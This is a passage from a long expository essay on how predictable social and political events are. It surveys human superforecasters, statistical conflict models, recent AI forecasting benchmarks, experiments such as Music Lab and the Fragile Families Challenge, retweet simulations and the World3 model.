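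The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, wrote in 2026 that he had not found a decisive refutation of their claim about forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he calls it a great test case. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that he extrapolates AI's progress at forecasting too readily, and that even a large irreducible error in forecasting would not justify conceding so much to them. The second objection seems right, because protein folding and election forecasting need not have the same limits. By mid-2026 the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were roughly level, which is consistent with AI either stopping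 near that level or soon passing humans. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years.

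## The record of forecasters, statistical models and AI systems

Hardly anyone scored political forecasts before the 1980s, so nobody knew who the best human forecasters were or how accurate they were. In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock joined a committee of the US National Research Council on how to avoid nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Almost none of the experts he talked to expected a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power the following year. Afterwards, both liberals and conservatives argued that events had proved them right. Tetlock decided to collect forecasts in advance and score them.

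### Tetlock's experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 they had given him about 82,000 probabilities. He asked, for example, whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev and whether Canada would break up. A typical question asked whether something, such as economic growth or repression, would increase, decrease or stay roughly the same.

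The average expert did roughly as well as someone who gives all three answers the same chance. Outcomes that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the outcomes they called certain did not happen. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat nearly all the experts. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did worse than the experts, so some knowledge did help.

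Tetlock also found that the way people reasoned mattered more to their accuracy than their politics or qualifications. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called people who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who combine many small ideas "foxes". Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough to build a persuasive case for whatever their big idea implied. Experts whom journalists often consulted were also more overconfident than the rest.

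Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. But how far ahead experts can forecast depends on the question. In 2023, he and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts had forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation still beat generalists, but specialists in borders did not. Building a nuclear weapon takes years and leaves visible traces, while a state can break up in a few months.

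### The tournaments that found superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five research teams had to submit a daily probability for each open question, such as whether any country would announce by a certain date that it was leaving the euro. There were about 500 questions, most of which resolved within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The project won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

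At the end of the first year, the project picked out the top 2% of its volunteers and called them superforecasters. Their Brier score was 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. In any large group, some people will do well by luck, and they should fall back towards the average the next year. Instead, the superforecasters as a group increased their lead, and about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, so most of the difference must have been skill.

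The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in probability, which improved their accuracy by about 10%, and others to teams, which were about 23% more accurate than individuals working alone. The evidence is weaker for the often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. The comparison was between a prediction market of analysts and a carefully weighted poll of volunteers, so the method of combining forecasts may account for part of the gap.

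Superforecasters could also predict further ahead. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Sotala cites a smaller gap, 300 days against 100. Neither comparison shows how well superforecasters predict events five years ahead, because the tournament had hardly any questions that looked that far into the future.

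### Statistical warning of war and unrest

A statistical model can cover every country every month, which would exhaust a team of people. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whom the CIA has funded since 1994, published the best-known such model in 2010. It estimates a country's risk of civil war or democratic collapse two years ahead from only four facts: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours are at war, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Type of regime mattered most. The odds of instability were roughly thirty times as high in partial democracies with bitter factional politics as in full autocracies.

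Jack Goldstone and his colleagues on the task force reported an accuracy of over 80%, using only a handful of variables and simple statistics. Since three of the four variables change slowly, such a model flags mostly the same countries every year, so it is better at predicting where trouble is likely than when it will happen.

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo also try to forecast the timing, using the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS). Every month they publish forecasts of deaths in armed conflict for each of the next 36 months, by country and, for Africa and the Middle East, by squares about 55 km across. They have also run competitions for outside researchers. Entrants in the 2020 competition had to forecast the change in the number of deaths, because a model can score very well on the number itself by assuming that next month will resemble this one. Averaging the entries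 gave better forecasts than the typical entry.

For the latest competition, which began in 2023, teams had to forecast the whole range of possible death tolls in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The main score extends the Brier score to numbers. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that at most $x$ people will die, and let $y$ be the number who do. The score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx,$$

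which adds up the Brier scores for the questions "will at most $x$ people die?" at every $x$. Lower is better. Suppose a quiet country has a 10% chance of a war that would kill 1,000 people next month, and otherwise nobody will die. A model that gives exactly these odds scores 10 if peace lasts and 810 if war breaks out, or 90 on average. A model that always forecasts zero deaths averages 100. The honest warning is only 10% better by this measure, although it's far more useful to an aid agency that has to decide where to send supplies.

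The organisers compared the entries with simple benchmarks, such as one that assumes a country's death tolls will stay in a range similar to the past year's. These benchmarks are hard to beat because wars tend to continue and peaceful countries tend to stay peaceful. But they can't predict a war in a country that has been at peace for years, which the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. Mueller and Rauh found that changes in the topics of newspaper articles help somewhat, though most of the countries their method flags stay peaceful.

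Peaceful mass uprisings seem even harder to forecast than wars. In 2017 the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder found that measures of grievance, economic development, people's capacity to organise and political opportunity had only limited power to predict where large nonviolent campaigns would begin. Kuran or Kurzman would have expected this, since none of the measures records how many other people each person thinks will march.

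### Why most alarms are false

The task force's accuracy of 80% sounds as if four out of five warnings should come true. They don't, because uprisings and civil wars are rare. Suppose that 1% of countries erupt in a given year, and that a model is right 80% of the time both for countries that will erupt and for those that will not. In 10,000 country-years, it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
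|---|---|---|---|
| Country erupts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Country stays quiet | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms are true, or

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.99} \approx 3.9\%.$$

Across 170 countries, the model would raise about 35 alarms a year, and one or two of them would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 80% of eruptions, it would have to raise no alarm for 99.2% of the countries that stayed quiet.

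The way researchers test a model can hide this problem. The task force compared each country that became unstable with three similar countries that did not, so a quarter of the sample became unstable. With that base rate, 57% of the alarms from an 80% accurate model would be true. If the same model were applied to the whole world, about 4% of its alarms would be true.

Such a model is still informative, because a country it flags has about fifteen times the risk of one it doesn't (3.9% against 0.25%). Whether that is enough depends on how the alarms are used. Sending a mediator costs little and does hardly any harm if the alarm is false. A ruler who responded to every alarm with mass arrests would be acting on a false alarm 96 times out of 100, and might provoke the uprising he feared.

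### Answers that leaked into the data

From 2016 onwards, several papers claimed that machine learning could predict civil wars much better than the older statistical models. Kapoor and Narayanan checked four of them in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) and found that all four had errors that let information about the answers into the models' inputs. When they corrected these errors, the new methods did no better than logistic regression, a technique political scientists had used for decades.

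Most of the errors came from filling gaps in the data. Poor countries at war often don't publish economic statistics, so researchers estimate the missing numbers from similar cases. Suppose a country's growth rate is missing for the year in which a war began. If the program that fills the gap uses data on whether a war began, it will enter the low growth typical of such years. The model then predicts the war from a growth figure that was itself estimated using the war. The mistake becomes visible only when someone tries to predict a future war, because the program can't yet use its outbreak to fill the gaps.

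Kapoor and Narayanan also counted 294 papers in 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage. In *Beyond Superintelligence*, a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh and Kapoor (2025) trace this wider search to the civil-war models. Because of leakage, forecasts of events that have already happened deserve less trust than forecasts written down beforehand. The problem is especially serious for AI language models, whose training data may include the outcome.

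### How AI systems caught up

Tournaments with live questions avoid the problem, since nobody knows the answers yet. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared leading language models with people on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' Brier scores appeared better than those of the site's general users but were significantly worse than a group of experts' scores. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

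Since July 2026, AI systems have matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters in three tests. The tests have quite different designs and weaknesses.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI systems answer new questions in every round. A program generates half of the questions from statistics such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, are about one-off events and come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions but slightly below them overall. If it were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least this far behind overall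 about 41% of the time.

The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems is indirect, because 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecaster gets credit only for beating the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. But only 57 of those questions have resolved, and the institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

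Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, though much of their accuracy comes from discussion and updating. It also points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mainly on looking up statistics. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the experiments with teams support its point about working alone. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers can enter many times. The best of several hundred entries will usually have had some luck.

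A bigger problem is that forecasters could see the market's price when they answered. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that simply copying those prices would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where answering 50% to everything scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Most entries therefore owed much of their score on market questions to the people who had bet in the markets.

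On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI victory at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The Hindustan Times reported that it beat four startups with more than $15 million in funding between them. Much of the skill may therefore come from language models that anyone can buy.

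But the Cup has only about fifty questions, and the best human forecasters don't all take part. In the spring, humans had taken the top two places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) compares Cup results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, one of the AI companies that compete in the Cup. He thinks the main advantage of AI systems is the amount of research they can do. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

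**FutureEval.** Metaculus also sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots, and this is the fairest of the three tests. Both teams answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones can't earn them a place. On a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

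$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right).$$

A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative average means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
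| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

If the professionals typically gave a 60% probability to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20.03 means that the bots would have given it about 49%. The equivalent figure is 59.3% for the spring score and 59.8% for the summer score. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but that when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

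*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by luck in more than nine seasons out of ten. But there were so few questions that either team could be several points better without the test detecting it. The slight improvement from spring to summer could also easily be luck. Some individual humans still have an edge. Professionals took the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

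### What the questions were about

All three tests mostly measure forecasts a few weeks or months ahead. Questions in the Metaculus Cup and FutureEval resolve within about four months. ForecastBench includes some dataset questions with much longer horizons, but it began only in 2024, so no forecast more than about two and a half years ahead can have been scored yet. AI systems have not been good at forecasting for long enough to have a record on five-year forecasts, the range at which Tetlock's experts were close to guessing.

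Few of the questions are about what large numbers of people will do of their own accord. The Cup's summer questions included whether a US state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, whether an outbreak of hantavirus would spread beyond a cruise ship, and how much oil would cost. FutureEval's included how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public. All three tests include some elections, which are mass behaviour, but elections have fixed dates and polls usually give a good idea of the result. Wilson's analysis of the spring season compares the teams by question format but not by subject, so it doesn't show how well either team predicts mass behaviour.

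ForecastBench comes closest, because one of the five datasets it draws questions from is ACLED, which counts battles, riots and protests around the world. A typical question is whether a country will have more riots in the next month than its recent average. A forecaster who said yes about Nepal at the start of September 2025 would have been right, but she would have got the same credit if riots had risen only slightly and the government had survived.

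The low base rate of upheavals also makes it hard to compare forecasters. In a hundred questions about events that each have a 1% chance of happening, one event would occur on average. A forecaster who could see uprisings coming and one who answered 1% every time would have nearly the same score in most seasons. To tell them apart, a tournament would need thousands of questions about unlikely upheavals, which is feasible for AI systems to answer but not for human professionals.

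Rulers also need conditional forecasts, which these tests mostly leave out. A government considering ending a petrol subsidy wants to know what will happen *if* it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause, just as police vans can be a good sign of a demonstration without being the reason for it.

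### How much room is left above the best humans

AI systems that match the best humans may still be far from the irreducible error, because the humans may be far from it too. Scores that looked good have kept improving. On the same 1,417 questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.129, compared with 0.138 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Both models were given the same research, so at least that much of the older model's error was due to its reasoning. The superforecasters' lead over the market in 2024 suggests that market prices aren't at the limit either, though it rests on 57 questions. De Neufville doubts that AI systems are near their ceiling, because they still have mundane faults that should be fixable, such as failing to open some web pages that people can read and sometimes misapplying the rules of probability.

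Copying could also make AI systems level off near human accuracy, even if greater accuracy is possible. A system that relies on market prices and analysts' articles will tend to be about as accurate as the people who produced them. If progress stops there, that would be weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that trained humans are already close to the limit. The evidence would be stronger if systems that had never seen a human forecast stopped improving at the same level.

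Researchers could learn more by averaging the probabilities given by the professionals and the bots in FutureEval. If the average were clearly more accurate than either team's forecasts, each team must have made errors that the other's forecasts helped correct, so neither could have reached the limit. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, which suggests that other bots could correct some of even the best bot's errors. If combining the human and bot forecasts brought no gain, however, both teams might simply be making the same mistakes.

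## Experiments that measure how predictable social outcomes are

A forecasting tournament can show who predicts best, but not how much better anyone could have done, because nobody can rerun an election or a war. Researchers have got around this problem for smaller matters by running the same song market many times, giving 160 teams the same data on the same children, and simulating billions of chains of retweets.

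### The same songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 people in all, mostly young Americans. Each time, the site randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors also saw how many earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, and visitors did not know that other worlds existed.

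The first group's choices show how appealing each song was to people who could not copy anyone. The same song could do very differently in different worlds, which would not happen if appeal alone decided success. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th with the independent listeners but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

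To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated the gap between a song's share of downloads in each pair of worlds, then averaged the gaps. A song with 2%, 4% and 6% of the downloads in three worlds would score about 2.7 points. Some gap would appear by chance even if nobody copied anyone else, because the average song got only about 20 downloads in each world. So the researchers also randomly split the independent group in half a thousand times and compared the halves. The gaps between the eight worlds were clearly larger than the gaps between these halves.

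In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the worlds listed the most downloaded songs at the top, which made people copy more. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the figures below. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if every song has the same share to nearly 1 if one song has everything.

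| | Random order | Most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Success was also about 50% more unpredictable in the second run, but this difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The site drew different people in the two runs (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), so the new layout may not explain all of the difference.

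Salganik and colleagues showed that knowing the songs and the audience's general tastes isn't enough to predict which songs will succeed. They go a little too far in concluding that success has inherent limits on its predictability, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". Laplace's intelligence would also know details such as that the third person to arrive would be a girl who especially liked acoustic ballads, and could work out each world's chart from them. A record company can't know such things before it releases a song, so for the company the error is irreducible.

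How much luck affects success also depends on how people choose. When Salganik and Watts repeated the second run with 2,930 mostly older people, copying again made success more unequal and less predictable. But success seemed more predictable than with the younger group. The researchers suspect this is because the older visitors who could see the counts played twice as many songs each, so they were less likely to miss good songs.

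In another experiment, with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts altered the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded less music overall. So someone who controlled the counts had considerable influence over a market whose hits nobody could have predicted, but could not simply choose the winners.

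### 160 teams and 12,942 variables

The Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020 in a paper with 112 authors, asked teams to predict outcomes in the lives of individual people. It used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave the teams 12,942 variables on each child from birth to age nine, drawn from interviews with parents, teachers and the children themselves. For 2,121 of the children, they also revealed six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The teams then had to predict the same outcomes for children whose results the organisers had withheld.

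The best R² was 0.19 for grades, similar for hardship, and close to zero for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is still $\sqrt{1-0.19}$, or 90%, of the error from guessing the average grade for every child. The best entries barely beat simple models with four variables, including the mother's education and how the child was doing at nine.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because 21% of the carers had lost a job but only 6% of the families had faced eviction. We therefore cannot use them to tell which parts of life depend most on luck.

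The teams used very different methods, from theories about families to machine learning with thousands of variables, but they tended to be wrong about the same children. This suggests that a better method would not have made the predictions much more accurate with these data. It is little evidence about whether better data would improve them.

### What the survey missed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They chose many of the children because their grades were far above or below what the best model had predicted. The main interviewer in each case did not know which children these were.

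They split the error in the same way as the earlier formula for the Brier score. Let $Y$ be a child's grade average, $X$ everything the survey recorded about her, and $\hat f(X)$ the model's prediction. Then

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

Suppose two children look identical in the survey, but one averages 2.0 and the other 4.0. The best possible prediction for both is 3.0, which leaves an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2.5 for both adds a learning error of 0.25.

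The interviews turned up several reasons why children who looked alike in the survey could end up with different grades (the names are pseudonyms, and grades run from 1 to 4):

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the model could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | While her mother was involved in dangerous crime, a neighbour and her grandparents looked after her |
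| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the worst answer in the survey was "not very close" |

A survey of nine-year-olds could not have recorded what Charles would do in the basement years later, but it could have asked about Lola's neighbour and offered Hennessey a stronger answer to choose. Still, different things had mattered to different children, so Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have much improved the predictions for everyone.

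Adding thousands of questions would also make a model harder to estimate. Even if an expert cut the variables down to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 children. The extra questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, so they could make predictions better or worse. Data on more children would reduce the learning error.

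These interviews are better for finding sources of error than for measuring them. A family can usually explain a child's bad grades afterwards, but another child may have gone through the same thing and done well. Charles's case suggests that some of the error came from the choice of what to predict. His grades recovered once his mother put the basement off limits, so his average over several years would probably have been easier to predict than his grades in that one term.

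Lundberg and colleagues advise officials to worry less about accuracy and more about whether using a prediction improves outcomes. A school that offered every pupil a quiet place to study might have helped Charles without predicting anything about him.

### A simulated ceiling for retweets

Twitter offered far more data than any survey of families. Martin and colleagues collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and tried to predict how many times people would share each post. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of data and tested them on the last week.

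A post's topic alone had almost no predictive value, with an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. Adding how widely the user's earlier posts had spread raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. Past success alone predicted nearly as well as everything else combined. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that most of the remaining variation was due to luck rather than factors they hadn't measured.

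To see how much luck there could be, they built an artificial Twitter with 7 million users, a few of whom had enormous followings. When someone shared a post, each follower passed it on with a fixed probability. How contagious a post was depended on $R_0$, the average number of new people that each sharer brought in. They started posts from 10,000 different users at 800 levels of $R_0$, and ran every combination 1,000 times, which makes 8 billion simulations. Any difference between the 1,000 runs of one combination must be luck, because they all began identically. The highest R² that anyone could achieve is therefore

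$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance between identical runs}}{\text{variance between all runs}}.$$

If all posts were equally contagious, at a level that fits the real Twitter, the ceiling was about 0.93. If $R_0$ averaged 0.2 and varied by only 15% from post to post, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew each post's exact $R_0$. It fell because the more contagious posts account for most of the variance and are much harder to predict. In a simpler model where everyone has the same chance of recruiting others, a post with an $R_0$ of 0.2 reaches 1.25 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A post with an $R_0$ of 0.8 reaches 5 people on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

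The best possible forecast is even less accurate when the forecaster misjudges how contagious posts are. When all posts were equally contagious, with an $R_0$ of 0.3, the best R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate of $R_0$ grew from 20% to 30%.

The simulation shows that modest randomness in each person's decision is enough to make it very uncertain how far a post will spread, even for someone who knows exactly how appealing it is and who posted it. It cannot prove that real sharing is a matter of luck, because the researchers programmed the followers to decide at random. A forecaster who knew which real followers were awake and which of them liked cats might predict sharing more accurately than this ceiling.

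### Whether low scores show a limit

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, argue that estimates of a ceiling can help show whether better methods are worth funding. If the best existing method is close to the ceiling, more work on methods is a waste of money, however poor the predictions are. Yan and Rahal doubt that anyone can know where the ceiling is, and they apply this argument to the interviews with the 40 families. They also worry that talk of unpredictability might discourage governments from using better predictions to prevent harm.

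Research on people's movements supports their caution. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues analysed the phone records of 50,000 people and calculated that a perfect method could correctly predict a person's whereabouts up to 93% of the time. In 2019 Vaibhav Kulkarni and colleagues reported that neural networks had exceeded limits of this kind on other datasets. The standard calculation had missed long-term patterns. Song's figure also shows that the limit can be very high, at least for habits as regular as commuting.

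Newer data have improved some predictions about people's lives. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published a model that treats the records of millions of Danes as sequences of events, much as a language model treats words. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, with just under 80% accuracy. But about half of the people in the test had died. In the general population, where deaths are much rarer, most of its predictions of death would be wrong, as with the civil-war models.

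*Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by children born in Britain in 1958. According to its full title, the language models did about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. This is impressive for a short piece of writing, though an essay is itself a sample of the ability the models had to predict. The children were all born in the same country and year, and their schooling may have little in common with that of pupils today.

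Neither study shows how far the Challenge's score of 0.19 could rise, because neither tried to predict the same outcomes for the same children. They do show that the Challenge's low scores do not apply to every question about a person's life. More data does not always add useful information. In 2021 Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues found that a few administrative records predicted Danish students' results considerably better than detailed data on their behaviour, much of it from their phones, and that combining the two did not improve the predictions.

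Anyone who expects the Challenge's score to rise should be able to name the missing information that would raise it. That is easy for Hennessey, but the information needed for Charles did not exist when the forecast was due. Including it would require waiting, which would make the six-year forecast much shorter.

### Unpredictable people and predictable crowds

A model that is badly wrong about each child can still be nearly right about the average of ten thousand children, as long as its errors are more or less independent. Suppose that $n$ people each do something with probability $p$, and that the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The variance of the share who do it is

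$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right].$$

In the earlier example of ten thousand marchers who each toss a coin, $\rho$ is zero, and a forecast of 5,000 will typically be off by about 50. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, a correlation almost impossible to notice between any two marchers, the typical error is about 500, or five percentage points. A larger crowd hardly reduces this percentage error, because the second term does not shrink as $n$ grows. With a million people, the forecast is still off by about five percentage points. People can become correlated by copying one another, as in threshold models, or because the same event, such as a rise in petrol prices, affects them all.

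This explains why Bakshy and others could predict the average spread of similar Twitter posts so well and the spread of any one post so badly. A post's spread combines many people's decisions, but those people respond to one another. The average covers many separate posts, and luck in one has little to do with luck in the next. Music Lab had the same pattern. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds and found that the averages from the first and second runs had a correlation of 0.93, so the average was quite predictable even though the result in any one world was not.

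A health ministry can rely on averages of this kind to plan for next year's births, since most couples decide more or less separately. Someone who wants to know whether a particular government will fall can't average over many outcomes, because the country, like a single Music Lab world, has only one history. They may still be able to predict the general pattern. Every world in the second Music Lab run was more unequal than any world in the first, so a forecaster could have predicted that listing songs by popularity would produce bigger hits, without knowing which songs they would be.

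## Models and simulations of whole populations

World3, the best-known model of the whole world, used only totals and averages. Later modellers simulated individuals, at first by giving each a few simple rules, and in recent years by using language models that answer questions as a particular person might.

### World3

World3 is the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a book that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the planet's future. The model simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 and has five parts: population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, explains that every quantity is a world total or average, so the model does not separate countries or social classes.

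To modellers, a stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, and a flow is whatever adds to it or drains it. The world's factories are a stock, with investment as the flow that adds to them and wear as the flow that reduces them. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. For example, factories make the machines for more factories, so industry grows exponentially until something stops it.

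In World3, one of the things that can stop it is the cost of resources. Extraction takes up 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the resources are gone. After that the cost rises steeply, and by the time a quarter is left, extraction takes up 60%. Let $K$ be the amount of capital and $f$ the share that extraction uses. In a simplified version, three units of capital make one unit of goods a year, people reinvest 30% of the goods, and a fourteenth of the capital wears out. Capital then changes each year by

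$$\Delta K = 0.3 \times \frac{(1-f)K}{3} - \frac{K}{14}.$$

Capital grows by 2.4% a year when $f$ is 5%, but shrinks by 3.1% a year when $f$ is 60%, even though people reinvest the same share of what they make. Delays make the decline worse. Pollution may take decades to reduce harvests and life expectancy, so by the time people notice the damage, much more is on its way.

In the "standard run" of *The Limits to Growth*, which keeps the relationships of 1900 to 1970 unchanged, growth continues into the early decades of this century and the system collapses around the middle of it. Effectively unlimited resources and much cleaner industry only postpone the collapse. The "stabilized world" scenario avoids it because people also choose to have two children and fewer material goods. The book did not predict a collapse before 2000, although critics have often claimed that it did. It describes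 its graphs as "indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only".

Turner compared three scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted much better than the other two. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the comparison with newer data, a later version of the model and four scenarios. She allowed a margin of about 20% for the level of each quantity and 50% for its rate of change. According to the website Resilience, two scenarios came closest. One has twice the standard run's resources and ends in collapse from pollution. The other has exceptionally fast technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

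The data therefore couldn't show whether the world was heading for collapse, because the standard run has growth continuing through most of the years that Turner and Herrington checked. A model in which growth never stopped might have fitted just as well. The next few years should be a harder test, because Resilience dates the fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and in population to the mid-2030s. But Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model to fit recent data better, which moved most of the peaks a few years later. The adjustment may be reasonable, but a forecast is hard to refute if its dates move with each update. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, add that some key quantities, such as resources and persistent pollution, are hard to check against available data.

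Economists such as Robert Solow objected that World3 has no prices, which would encourage people to use less of a scarce resource and look for substitutes. Herrington replies that Solow expected governments to tax fossil fuels, but they still subsidise them. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, has conceded that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed.

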